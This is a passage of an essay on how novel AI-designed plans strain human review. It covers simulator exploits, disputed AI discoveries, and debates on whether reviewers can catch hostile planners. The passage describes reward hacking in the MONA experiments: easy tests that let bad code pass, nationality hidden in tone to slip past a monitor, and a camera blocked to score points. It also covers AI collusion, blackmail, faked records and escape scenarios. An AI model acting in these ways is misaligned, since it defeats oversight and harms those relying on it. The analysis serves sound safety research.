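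Dharna and colleagues note that people at first dismissed some computer-designed experiments as impossible, but later work validated them. Krenn suspected a programming error when one design seemed to produce more entanglement than its parts should allow. The design made the photon paths from different crystals overlap so completely that nobody could tell which crystal had produced a photon. Other physicists had demonstrated this technique in 1991, but few had used it since. Krenn's group turned it into a general method for designing further experiments.

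Much the same happened with detectors for gravitational waves, the tiny ripples in space that colliding black holes send out. LIGO, the American observatory that first detected them, compares laser beams in two arms, each four kilometers long. In 2025 Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published dozens of computer-generated designs for future detectors. They calculated that the best could increase the volume of space within range up to 50-fold for some signals. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so a 50-fold increase would mean detecting those signals from about 3.7 times as far away. Nobody has built any of the designs yet.

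Adhikari, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, told Quanta Magazine that the early designs looked like "alien things" and had no symmetry. One contained an extra three-kilometer ring in which light circulated before it reached the sensor. He said he would have called the idea ridiculous if a student had suggested it. The team took months to work out that the ring probably reduced quantum noise by a principle that Russian physicists had described decades earlier but nobody had tried.

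In both cases, the combination that astonished physicists was new but included an idea from their own literature. Older searches also often produced known designs. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that, according to the NASA engineer Jason Lohn, several algorithms had reproduced designs that were already patented.

The radio-frequency chip designs that Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University published in 2024 are harder to explain. Such chips handle the signals of mobile phones and radar. Designers usually start from a few standard metal shapes, but Sengupta's group divided the metal into a grid of tiny squares, each either filled or empty. Even a grid of 20 by 20 squares has about 10^120 patterns. The group trained a neural network on simulations to predict a pattern's effect almost instantly, and a search then found designs within minutes. The results look like random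 blots. The group had some manufactured, including an amplifier that worked from roughly 30 to more than 90 billion cycles a second, an unusually wide range. The measurements broadly agreed with the predictions.

Sengupta said in Princeton's announcement, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." Maxwell's equations determine what every pattern in these chips does, but engineers lack the kind of explanation they are used to. Thompson describes how people make design manageable by dividing a system into parts, limiting how the parts affect each other, and then understanding each part separately. A search that scores only overall performance doesn't need to divide a design this way. In the Princeton chips, almost every square may affect what the others do, so nobody can say what any one area is for.

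That makes the chips the best physical candidates for strategies people can't understand, but they don't clearly qualify. An engineer can calculate what a chip will do, and change a square to see what difference it makes. Researchers might also find simpler versions that work nearly as well, as mathematicians did with the proof about Landau–Siegel zeros. Sengupta also says the method still produces faulty designs that people have to correct.

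### When the search finds an error in the simulator

The simulator scores a search's results, so the search will exploit the simulator's errors as readily as real physics. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, is the best-known collection of examples.

The computer scientist Robert Feldt used a genetic algorithm to evolve a program that would control the brakes that stop an aircraft when it lands on a short runway. The program had to stop the plane while keeping the forces on it low. The algorithm soon found solutions that looked perfect because they applied forces too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero. The simulator recorded no force, although a real plane would have broken up.

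Engineers call the difference between a design's simulated and real behavior the *reality gap*. Layzell's oscillators showed it in the opposite direction, because they worked on the bench but did not oscillate in simulation. In both directions, simulators are least accurate for the designs that depend most on exact details. This is a particular problem for unfamiliar strategies, because people usually check a simulator against designs they already know. An engineer who has tested an aircraft simulator only on ordinary wings knows little about its accuracy for a very different wing.

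One remedy is to stop the search from relying on details that may not be real. In the 1990s Nick Jakobi, also at Sussex, added random variation to the doubtful parts of his robot simulations. Only control programs that tolerated the variation scored well, and some of them worked on real robots. Thompson proposed a similar method for hardware: testing each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that the search could not adapt to just one chip.

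These methods make designs more reliable, but they also remove some of the unfamiliar ones. A search that tests its circuits in ten different rooms would probably never build a radio that depends on one room's computers. A planner that needs reliable designs therefore has a reason to avoid effects that occur in only one place, although it would still favor a new regularity that holds everywhere.

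### New materials on paper and in the furnace

Chemists can simulate crystals approximately with density functional theory, and they can check the results slowly by making the crystals. In November 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind announced that their system GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of them stable enough to be worth making. GNoME generated many candidates by swapping elements in known crystals, then predicted whether each candidate would be stable or would tend to turn into other compounds.

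Two materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, examined GNoME's list in 2024. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that were all three of new, credible and useful. Many of the listed compounds were minor variations on known ones, and thousands contained radioactive elements too scarce for anyone to use in a product. In their assessment, GNoME searched a huge space and returned mostly the results of a known method.

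A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, tried to make predicted materials. It mixed powders, heated them in furnaces and identified the products by X-ray, with little human help. Its developers reported in 2023 that it had made 41 of 58 new target compounds in 17 days. Most of the successful recipes came from models trained on published recipes.

A team that included Leslie Schoop of Princeton and Robert Palgrave of University College London checked the data and concluded in 2024 that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found mistakes in how its software read the X-ray patterns. They also found a more basic problem, which was that the predictions assume each kind of atom has its own place in the crystal, but in many real crystals two similar metals share the same places at random. The ordered version counts as new in the database while the disordered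 one may have been known for decades, and their X-ray patterns can look almost alike. The team judged that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, replied that people could analyze the data more carefully, but that the aim was to show what a laboratory could do by itself.

The case shows that even a real experiment can give poor feedback. The furnace produced a real compound each time, but the software misidentified it. A planner that learned from those readings would have grown more confident in wrong predictions, and making more samples would not have corrected them.

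### An enzyme system and four years of earlier work

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced an apparent discovery from old data. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says Claude found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists." The search concerned *reverse transcriptases*, enzymes that read RNA and make DNA with the matching sequence. Biotechnologists already use some to copy RNA and edit genes.

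According to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 copies of Claude spent 21 hours searching DNA databases. They gathered more than 200,000 enzyme genes and narrowed these to 3,500 candidates, then to 20. One copy noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme in *jumbo phages*, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues say that ordinary search software would probably miss such a pattern because it sorts genes only by features people have specified in advance. Session records show that Claude found the repeats by reading the DNA sequence directly.

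The claim was narrower than some headlines suggested. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that earlier studies had identified the enzyme. Anthropic claimed only the wider system as new, which includes the repeats and a second protein of unknown function. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that Amodei acknowledged that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system.

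Even the wider system may not have been new. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told reporters that he and his colleagues had studied the same systems for four years without publishing their results (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). By his account, he came across the enzymes in 2022, and a company he advised included them in a patent filing in 2023. He says his group had also recognized the repeats and the associated protein more than a year before the announcement. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, confirmed that he had discussed the systems with Mestre for years and that many others knew about them.

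Mestre had also used Claude for his research and had shared with it drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about the enzymes. He suggested that Anthropic might have trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that nobody has established that Anthropic used his work. According to Scripps News, Mestre told CNN that he now thinks it more likely that scientists guided the search more than the word "autonomous" suggests. Several of the paper's authors are experts in this area, and Anthropic has not published the exact prompts.

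The dispute matters for scientific credit, but on either account people could find the system, because a few apparently had, using ordinary methods. If Anthropic's account is right, Claude did in less than a day a search that might take an expert weeks or months, and the case is good evidence that AI can notice facts in old data that most specialists have missed. If unpublished work reached the model or the people directing it, the case is much weaker evidence of what a planner can find for itself.

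Nobody yet knows what the system does. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* describes the first tests. Anthropic's team reanalyzed data from a 2022 experiment on infected bacteria, which Mestre's group had used a year before them, and saw that the repeats produced many small RNA molecules. They then put the repeats into other bacteria, which also made the small RNAs. But they had not shown that the enzyme worked, or that it used those RNAs to make DNA. A planner would still have to find out whether the system can edit genes before using it for that.

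### Faster laboratories and familiar methods

AI systems have had clearer success in 2026 with binders, proteins that stick to a chosen target, because a laboratory can test many of them quickly. Many medicines work by binding to a molecule in the body and blocking or activating it. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* says protein engineers used to spend months designing a binder for each new target, until specialized AI programs sped up the work. Claude used such programs to design its binders. Adaptyv Bio, a company with automated laboratories, and the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience then tested them.

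pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* reports that 22.6 and 26.7 percent of the designs worked when two versions of Claude handled all 15 targets in one session. The rate rose to 35.1 percent when Claude worked on each target separately. Typical projects get 10 to 15 percent. For most of the targets that Adaptyv Bio had also used in design contests, Claude's best binder held on more tightly than the winning human entry. However, Claude had access to the entries for four of the six contests and was merely told not to use them. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* adds that the results are Anthropic's own and that no outside scientists have reviewed them, although the two companies did the measurements.

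If the figures hold up, they show a planner that uses known methods much better than most people do, but not a new way for proteins to bind. The same goes for a second test in that announcement, in which Claude analyzed a chemical sample and wrote its report in under 25 minutes. A chemist would need 30 to 60 minutes for the analysis, and the laboratory's finished report had arrived four days after the first measurement. Claude's speed saves time after an experiment but doesn't shorten the experiment itself.

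Adaptyv Bio expects AI systems to send thousands of designs to automated laboratories and learn from the results. This would give a planner in biology something closer to the feedback that Thompson's search had, and unfamiliar designs might then become more common. Robots can already run standard tests in large numbers, but an unfamiliar strategy is most likely to need unusual experiments, which are harder to automate. Scripps News quotes Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, as saying that robots are not close to doing the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct. People still carry out all the experiments in Anthropic's laboratory.

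### Molecular nanotechnology

Writers on AI risk often cite molecular nanotechnology as an example of what a superintelligence could build. The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and analyzed it in detail in *Nanosystems* (1992). He proposed machines the size of large molecules that would hold reactive molecules in exact positions and bond them together one at a time. Such machines could make parts from diamond-like material, which is far stiffer than the proteins in living cells. Drexler calculated from known physics how well the machines should work, but nobody has built one.

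Yudkowsky uses these calculations in *AGI Ruin* as a minimum estimate of what a superintelligence could achieve. In his scenario, an AI designs proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny factory, which then builds tougher, diamond-like machines that can copy themselves.

People have discussed such machines for forty years, so the goal is within human concepts. Nobody knows how to build them, and doing so might depend on facts chemists have not discovered. The dispute is therefore mainly about how much of the method a planner could work out without experiments.

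The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley doubted that any route exists. He argued in 2001 that a machine would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms around a reaction, that the fingers would not fit in the space, and that atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that his machines needed no such fingers, because enzymes and ribosomes (the parts of a cell that build proteins) already bring molecules together precisely enough to react. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and cannot make diamond. Drexler therefore has a good case that machines can assemble molecules, but a weaker one that they can assemble the materials he had in mind. In 2006 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that scientists could not yet reliably predict how fast or accurately such machines would work, and recommended experiments.

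titotal looked at what those experiments had achieved in a 2023 post on "diamondoid bacteria," Yudkowsky's name for the machines in his scenario. He found a small group of theorists and very few experiments. Researchers had moved single silicon atoms by mechanical force, but nobody had built even a simple diamond structure in this way. A five-year British project that set out to test the theorists' proposals on diamond ended up working mainly with silicon. titotal also pointed out that accurate simulations of these reactions need enormous computing power. He concluded that an AI would need a long program of experiments and could not go straight from theory to working machines.

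Supporters of Yudkowsky's argument have two good replies. One is that slow progress by a handful of researchers with little money is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do. The other is that the argument does not depend on diamond machines. Bacteria already copy themselves from common materials, so physics allows self-copying machines, and a planner could improve on biology without matching Drexler's designs. This second reply makes the scenario less exotic, and therefore more plausible, because it relies on proteins, which biologists already know how to make and measure.

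Protein design also gives a rough idea of how much testing such a project would take. Suppose a simple factory needs 100 new parts, each with a 35 percent chance of working, which is about the best rate Anthropic reported for binders. If the planner builds the factory without testing the parts first, the chance that all 100 work is about 1 in 10^46. If it can test parts one at a time, it needs fewer than 300 tests on average. To have an even chance of success without testing, each part would need a 99.3 percent chance of working.

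The calculation ignores how the parts interact, which would make the task harder. It also uses binders, which only have to stick to something, as a stand-in for working machine parts. But it suggests that we could follow the dispute as AI systems improve by tracking how many of their untested designs for new kinds of protein machine work. If 99 out of 100 do, Yudkowsky's scenario will need far fewer experiments than titotal expects. At the rates reported in 2026, a planner would have to test its parts as it went along.

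## What each view means for people who review AI plans

Suppose floods cost a river city an average of $100 million a year, and its council asks an AI planner to reduce the losses. Before the city spends any money, a human reviewer has to decide whether the AI's plan is safe and likely to work. Her options depend on how new the plan is. Four invented plans, one for each grade of novelty, illustrate this.

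### One city, four plans

The *levee plan* raises the earth banks along the river by a meter and buys out the houses on the lowest streets. Many cities have done both, so the reviewer can start by checking their records for how often similar banks leaked or collapsed. She can also check whether people built more houses behind the higher banks, which makes the damage worse when water does get over them. Her main worry is whether this river is enough like the rivers in those cities.

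The *tank plan* combines weather forecasts, 20,000 household rain tanks that hold five cubic meters each, and valves that a computer opens before a storm so that the emptied tanks can catch the rain. The reviewer can look up how often such valves fail and how accurate the forecasts are, but no city has used them together. If a storm arrives earlier than forecast, the tanks will empty into a river that is already rising. Emptying them all within an hour would add about 28 cubic meters of water a second, even if every valve worked as designed. The reviewer therefore has to test the parts together, first by replaying past storms in a simulator and then by trying the system in one district. She can't test every combination, because a system with just ten parts has more than 1,000 combinations of two or more parts.

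Under the *mineral plan*, the city would scatter a cheap white powder over the farmland upstream every autumn. The reviewer sees no reason why this would help, so she asks what she is missing. The planner replies that the powder makes certain soil bacteria open tiny channels, so the ground absorbs 30 percent more rain. No soil scientist has seen this effect, but the city can test it before approving the plan. It could treat 20 randomly chosen plots, leave 20 others alone, and measure how fast water sinks into each. If the effect is real, engineers can estimate what it would do to the river. However, the test would not show whether the powder gets into wells or harms crops ten years later. Because the effect is new, the reviewer also knows less than usual about what else to measure.

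The *gate plan* is a timetable for opening and closing 300 gates and pumps. The planner explains it as well as it can, but experts study the explanation for years without understanding why the timetable should work. They can still use software to prove that the timetable never raises the water above the walls in a given model of the river. As with the machine-checked proofs of 2026, someone has to check that the formal statement means what it is supposed to mean, and here the model also has to match the river. The city's only other option is to run the timetable on a small tributary and observe the results.

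Observation is a poor way to learn about rare disasters. A flood with a 1 percent chance each year has less than a 10 percent chance of happening during a ten-year trial. Even for ordinary storms, the reviewer would need to see the plan handle about 300 without failing before she could be 95 percent confident that it fails in fewer than one in 100. She needs far fewer observations for the levee plan because she knows why a bank holds back water.

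### Can people judge a plan that relies on facts they lack?

Yudkowsky thinks human review fails well before a plan becomes as strange as the gate plan. In *AGI Ruin* he argues that people cannot foresee all the options a smarter system considers, or trace all the effects of its plans in a world they only partly understand. He is mainly concerned with *pivotal acts*, which are actions drastic enough to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. If people cannot already perform such an act, the AI must have worked out something about the world that they don't know, so Yudkowsky concludes that they could not predict all the results from their own knowledge. He argues that an AI whose plans had effects people could fully understand in advance would be much weaker than humans in that field.

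Yudkowsky also assumes that the planner may want to deceive its reviewers. An honest planner that knew the powder would poison wells would say so, but a hostile one could suggest a field test that never involved the wells. He points out that people also could not guarantee that a plan by a hostile human as clever as themselves was safe.

Yudkowsky and Soares now make a similar claim about *alignment*, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) reports their claim that humans "simply can't tell" which proposed solutions are right, and considers it rather bold.

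In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2022) calls Yudkowsky's view of review "probably wrong and clearly overconfident." In his experience, checking an idea is much easier than inventing it in almost every field of research and development. For example, a physicist who could never have invented general relativity can confirm that it explains the observations, and a customer can find out whether a computer chip is fast without knowing how to make one.

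But checking a plan can be easier than inventing it and still be too hard. If people would need 1,000 years to invent the mineral plan and 50 years to check it, the council could not use it safely this decade.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also have different planners in mind. Christiano thinks AI systems will transform the world by being fast and inexpensive, well before they need a superhuman understanding of most of it. He expects early systems to carry out large projects by combining many smaller tasks, each with quick feedback. Much of their scientific knowledge may come from reasoning and experimentation that human scientists would recognize. Yudkowsky expects an AI's thoughts to be "utterly alien," and he worries mainly about a system that already understands much that humans don't.

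They also disagree about whether other AIs could help the reviewer. Christiano suggests training AIs to find compelling objections to each other's proposals. The reviewer might never think of the wells herself, but she could have the water tested if an AI critic mentioned them. Yudkowsky thinks sufficiently advanced AIs would cooperate with each other against humans, so a critic might approve a harmful design in return for a share of the gains. Christiano replies that developers can use training to select critics that compete well, instead of relying on the critics' own incentives. This disagreement may matter most in practice, because a reviewer without help has little chance of finding a side effect that no human knows about.

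Christiano accepts that review could fail. An AI might tamper with sensors by using facts so unfamiliar that people would not recognize the tampering even after examining its proposed actions for a very long time. Some bad actions might also have no effects people could recognize for many years. These cases are close to what Yudkowsky calls strong uncontainability. He and Christiano therefore disagree more about how soon reviewers will face such plans, and how much useful work AIs will have done by then, than about whether such plans are possible.

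In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) thinks review often fails even for ordinary products, because buyers don't know what to pay attention to. He believes most things in his house have faults he would have paid to avoid had he known. One of his examples is a portable air conditioner with a single hose. It blows indoor air out of the house, so warm air leaks in to replace it, but a shopper who feels the cold air may never think of this.

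Readers of Wentworth's post answer that a product can be well worth buying even if it has faults. That is true of a refrigerator, but one serious fault in a flood plan could kill people. Another reader observes that checking a plan can be harder than inventing one, because planners can stick to methods they understand, while a reviewer has to deal with whatever methods someone else has used. This makes Christiano's argument weaker for the plans that matter most here, because his examples come mostly from fields where the reviewer already knows what a good result looks like.

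Still, a strange plan can be easier to check than a more familiar one. The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that people can evaluate some kinds of alignment research more easily than others, and the same is true of plans. General relativity was a great conceptual leap, but astronomers could test its predictions. The mineral plan is stranger than the tank plan, but one cheap field test might settle its main claim before anyone could simulate all the ways the tanks, valves and forecasts might interact.

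### What experiments give a reviewer

If the bottleneck view is right, a planner with an unfamiliar idea usually has to test it, and people can inspect the results before the plan goes ahead. To test the mineral plan, somebody has to buy the powder, find land and wait for rain. The council can stop after any stage. The reviewer also learns how far to trust the planner. If it predicted that treated soil would absorb 30 percent more water and the measured figure is 5 percent, she has good reason to doubt its other predictions.

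A hostile planner would also face obstacles in the real world. Yudkowsky and Soares's book tells a story about an AI called Sable that escapes its developers' control and starts a pandemic. Kraus observes that the obstacles Sable overcomes are also opportunities for people to stop it. For example, AI companies and biological laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap language models could scan a more powerful AI's memories and messages for signs of malice. People would have fewer of these opportunities if the AI could replace most of its experiments with simulations and existing data.

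People can also miss what the experiments show. Suppose a planner runs 2,000 experiments a day in automated laboratories, and its reviewers read 20 of the reports, chosen at random. They would have an even chance of reading at least one alarming report only if about 70 of that day's reports were alarming. They could use software to pick out the worrying reports, but then they would depend on the software. The reports may also be wrong. A-Lab's software misread its X-ray patterns by accident, and a hostile planner could deliberately choose measurements that hide harm. Reviewers therefore need control over what the experiments measure, as well as access to the results.

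### Harmful plans made of familiar steps

Even if AI planners used only known methods, their plans could be extremely dangerous. Karnofsky argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat all of humanity if they worked together against people. Using estimates by Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that whoever trained the first such AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is more than 1,000 times the number of people who work at Google or Intel, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

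These copies could earn money and rent more computers. They could recruit human allies with promises or blackmail, and fake the records that their owners see. Once they had property where nobody could shut them down, they could develop weapons and build military equipment.

The number of copies depends on rough estimates of computing costs, and Karnofsky does not settle whether AIs would want to attack people. But his argument shows that a reviewer cannot assume a plan is safe because its steps are familiar. She might separately approve thousands of ordinary steps, such as renting a server or hiring a contractor, without noticing what they were for. One advantage she has over the reviewer of the mineral plan is that people know a lot about fraud and blackmail and have ways to investigate them.

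A plan can also be too long to check, even if nobody means any harm. Suppose the levee plan has 10,000 steps, each with a one in 10,000 chance of containing a serious mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the plan has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one. If a reviewer catches nine out of ten mistakes, the chance that she misses at least one is about 10 percent. She would do much worse against a hostile planner, which could put the faults where she was least likely to look.

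### Training a planner to take steps people understand

Another approach is to train the planner so that it doesn't learn strategies its overseers can't follow. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, compares the strategies human experts can understand to the area lit by a spotlight. Other researchers try to widen the spotlight by making people better reviewers, while the DeepMind researchers try to keep the AI inside it.

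They want to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an AI gets a high score in a way its designers would not want. It is especially hard to detect when the AI uses several steps, since an early step can weaken a later check. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such strategies because it trains the AI to choose actions that maximize

immediate reward + expected sum of all later rewards.

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, changes this to

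immediate reward + overseer's approval.

The overseer's approval is her forecast of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what it led to. So the AI gets no extra approval for a strange first step that helps ten steps later unless she can see in advance why it would help.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three small experiments. In one, a language model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. Under both methods, it earned points for correct tests, even very easy ones, and for a program that passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests so easy that a bad program could pass. The model trained with MONA scored lower in training, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start so that it would have room to improve,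 which may have affected how it learned.

Another experiment used invented loan applications. An applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision 70 percent of the time, and nationality predicted it every time. The model had to rewrite the application without the nationality and then decide from the rewritten version alone. A second model penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. For example, it described the same finances more doubtfully for English applicants than for Welsh ones. The second model almost never detected this. The model trained with MONA did not use nationality, and scored about as well as it could have without it.

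The researchers once reversed the penalty by accident, so that the model earned points for mentioning nationality, and it still used the hidden code. So the penalty may not have taught the model to hide what it was doing. The researchers suspect that it was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

The third experiment was a simple simulated world in which an AI earned a point for each block it pushed into a hole. The game ended when a camera detected a block going in. An AI trained to look far enough ahead used one block to obstruct the camera's view and then pushed both blocks into the hole. The AI trained with MONA pushed in one block, as the designers intended.

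The researchers also tried basing approval on results. In the loan task, they gave each rewritten application to a fixed copy of the model and used the quality of the copy's decision as the approval. The hidden code came back, because tone influenced the copy's decisions too. This is a problem for a plan like the gate plan, which people can judge only by its results. Rewarding a planner for results encourages it to learn tricks its overseers don't understand, and MONA works by removing that incentive.

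These experiments show that the method can work in simple settings, but two of them had only two steps and used a model much weaker than those of 2026. MONA also cannot stop an AI from cheating within a single step, for example by writing a flattering answer or a program that contains the expected results instead of computing them. Overseers would therefore have to keep each step small enough to check. Farquhar and colleagues say this might be a severe restriction for a strongly superhuman planner.

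### What the restriction would cost

A planner trained with MONA can still do better than people, because an overseer may recognize a good step that she would not have thought of. This advantage depends on Christiano's claim that checking is easier than inventing. But Farquhar and colleagues accept that AlphaGo's move 37 would have been difficult or impossible to find with MONA, since experts did not see its value beforehand.

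Overseers can reduce this loss by working harder to understand a step before they judge it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest commissioning a research project or setting up a prediction market, where people bet on whether the step will help. For the mineral plan, soil scientists could independently study the powder's effect, and the overseer could then approve it because she understood what it did. But if overseers used a prediction market for the loan task, traders who noticed the hidden code might bet that the AI would score well without telling anyone that it was cheating.

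The gate plan would remain out of reach. Suppose the tank plan would save the city $1 billion over its lifetime, while the gate plan would save $1.5 billion if it is sound. There is also a 2 percent chance that the gate plan has a hidden flaw, in which case it saves nothing and causes damage *D*. Its expected value, in billions of dollars, is

0.98 × 1.5 − 0.02 × *D* = 1.47 − 0.02 × *D*.

This is more than the $1 billion from the tank plan as long as *D* is below $23.5 billion. A flood plan for one city might well meet that condition, and the council would then lose money on average by insisting on a plan it understood. If no plan it understood worked, the gate plan would be worth the risk as long as *D* was below $73.5 billion. A plan to release a self-copying organism could do far more than $73.5 billion in damage.

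Farquhar and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that they did not recommend MONA for the systems of that time, which they thought could do only limited harm. Systems had become more capable by 2026. Whether the restriction is worth its cost also depends on the chance of a hidden flaw, which the reviewer would have to estimate for a plan she could not understand. If that chance were 10 percent instead of 2 percent, the gate plan would be worth choosing over the tank plan only if *D* was below $3.5 billion.
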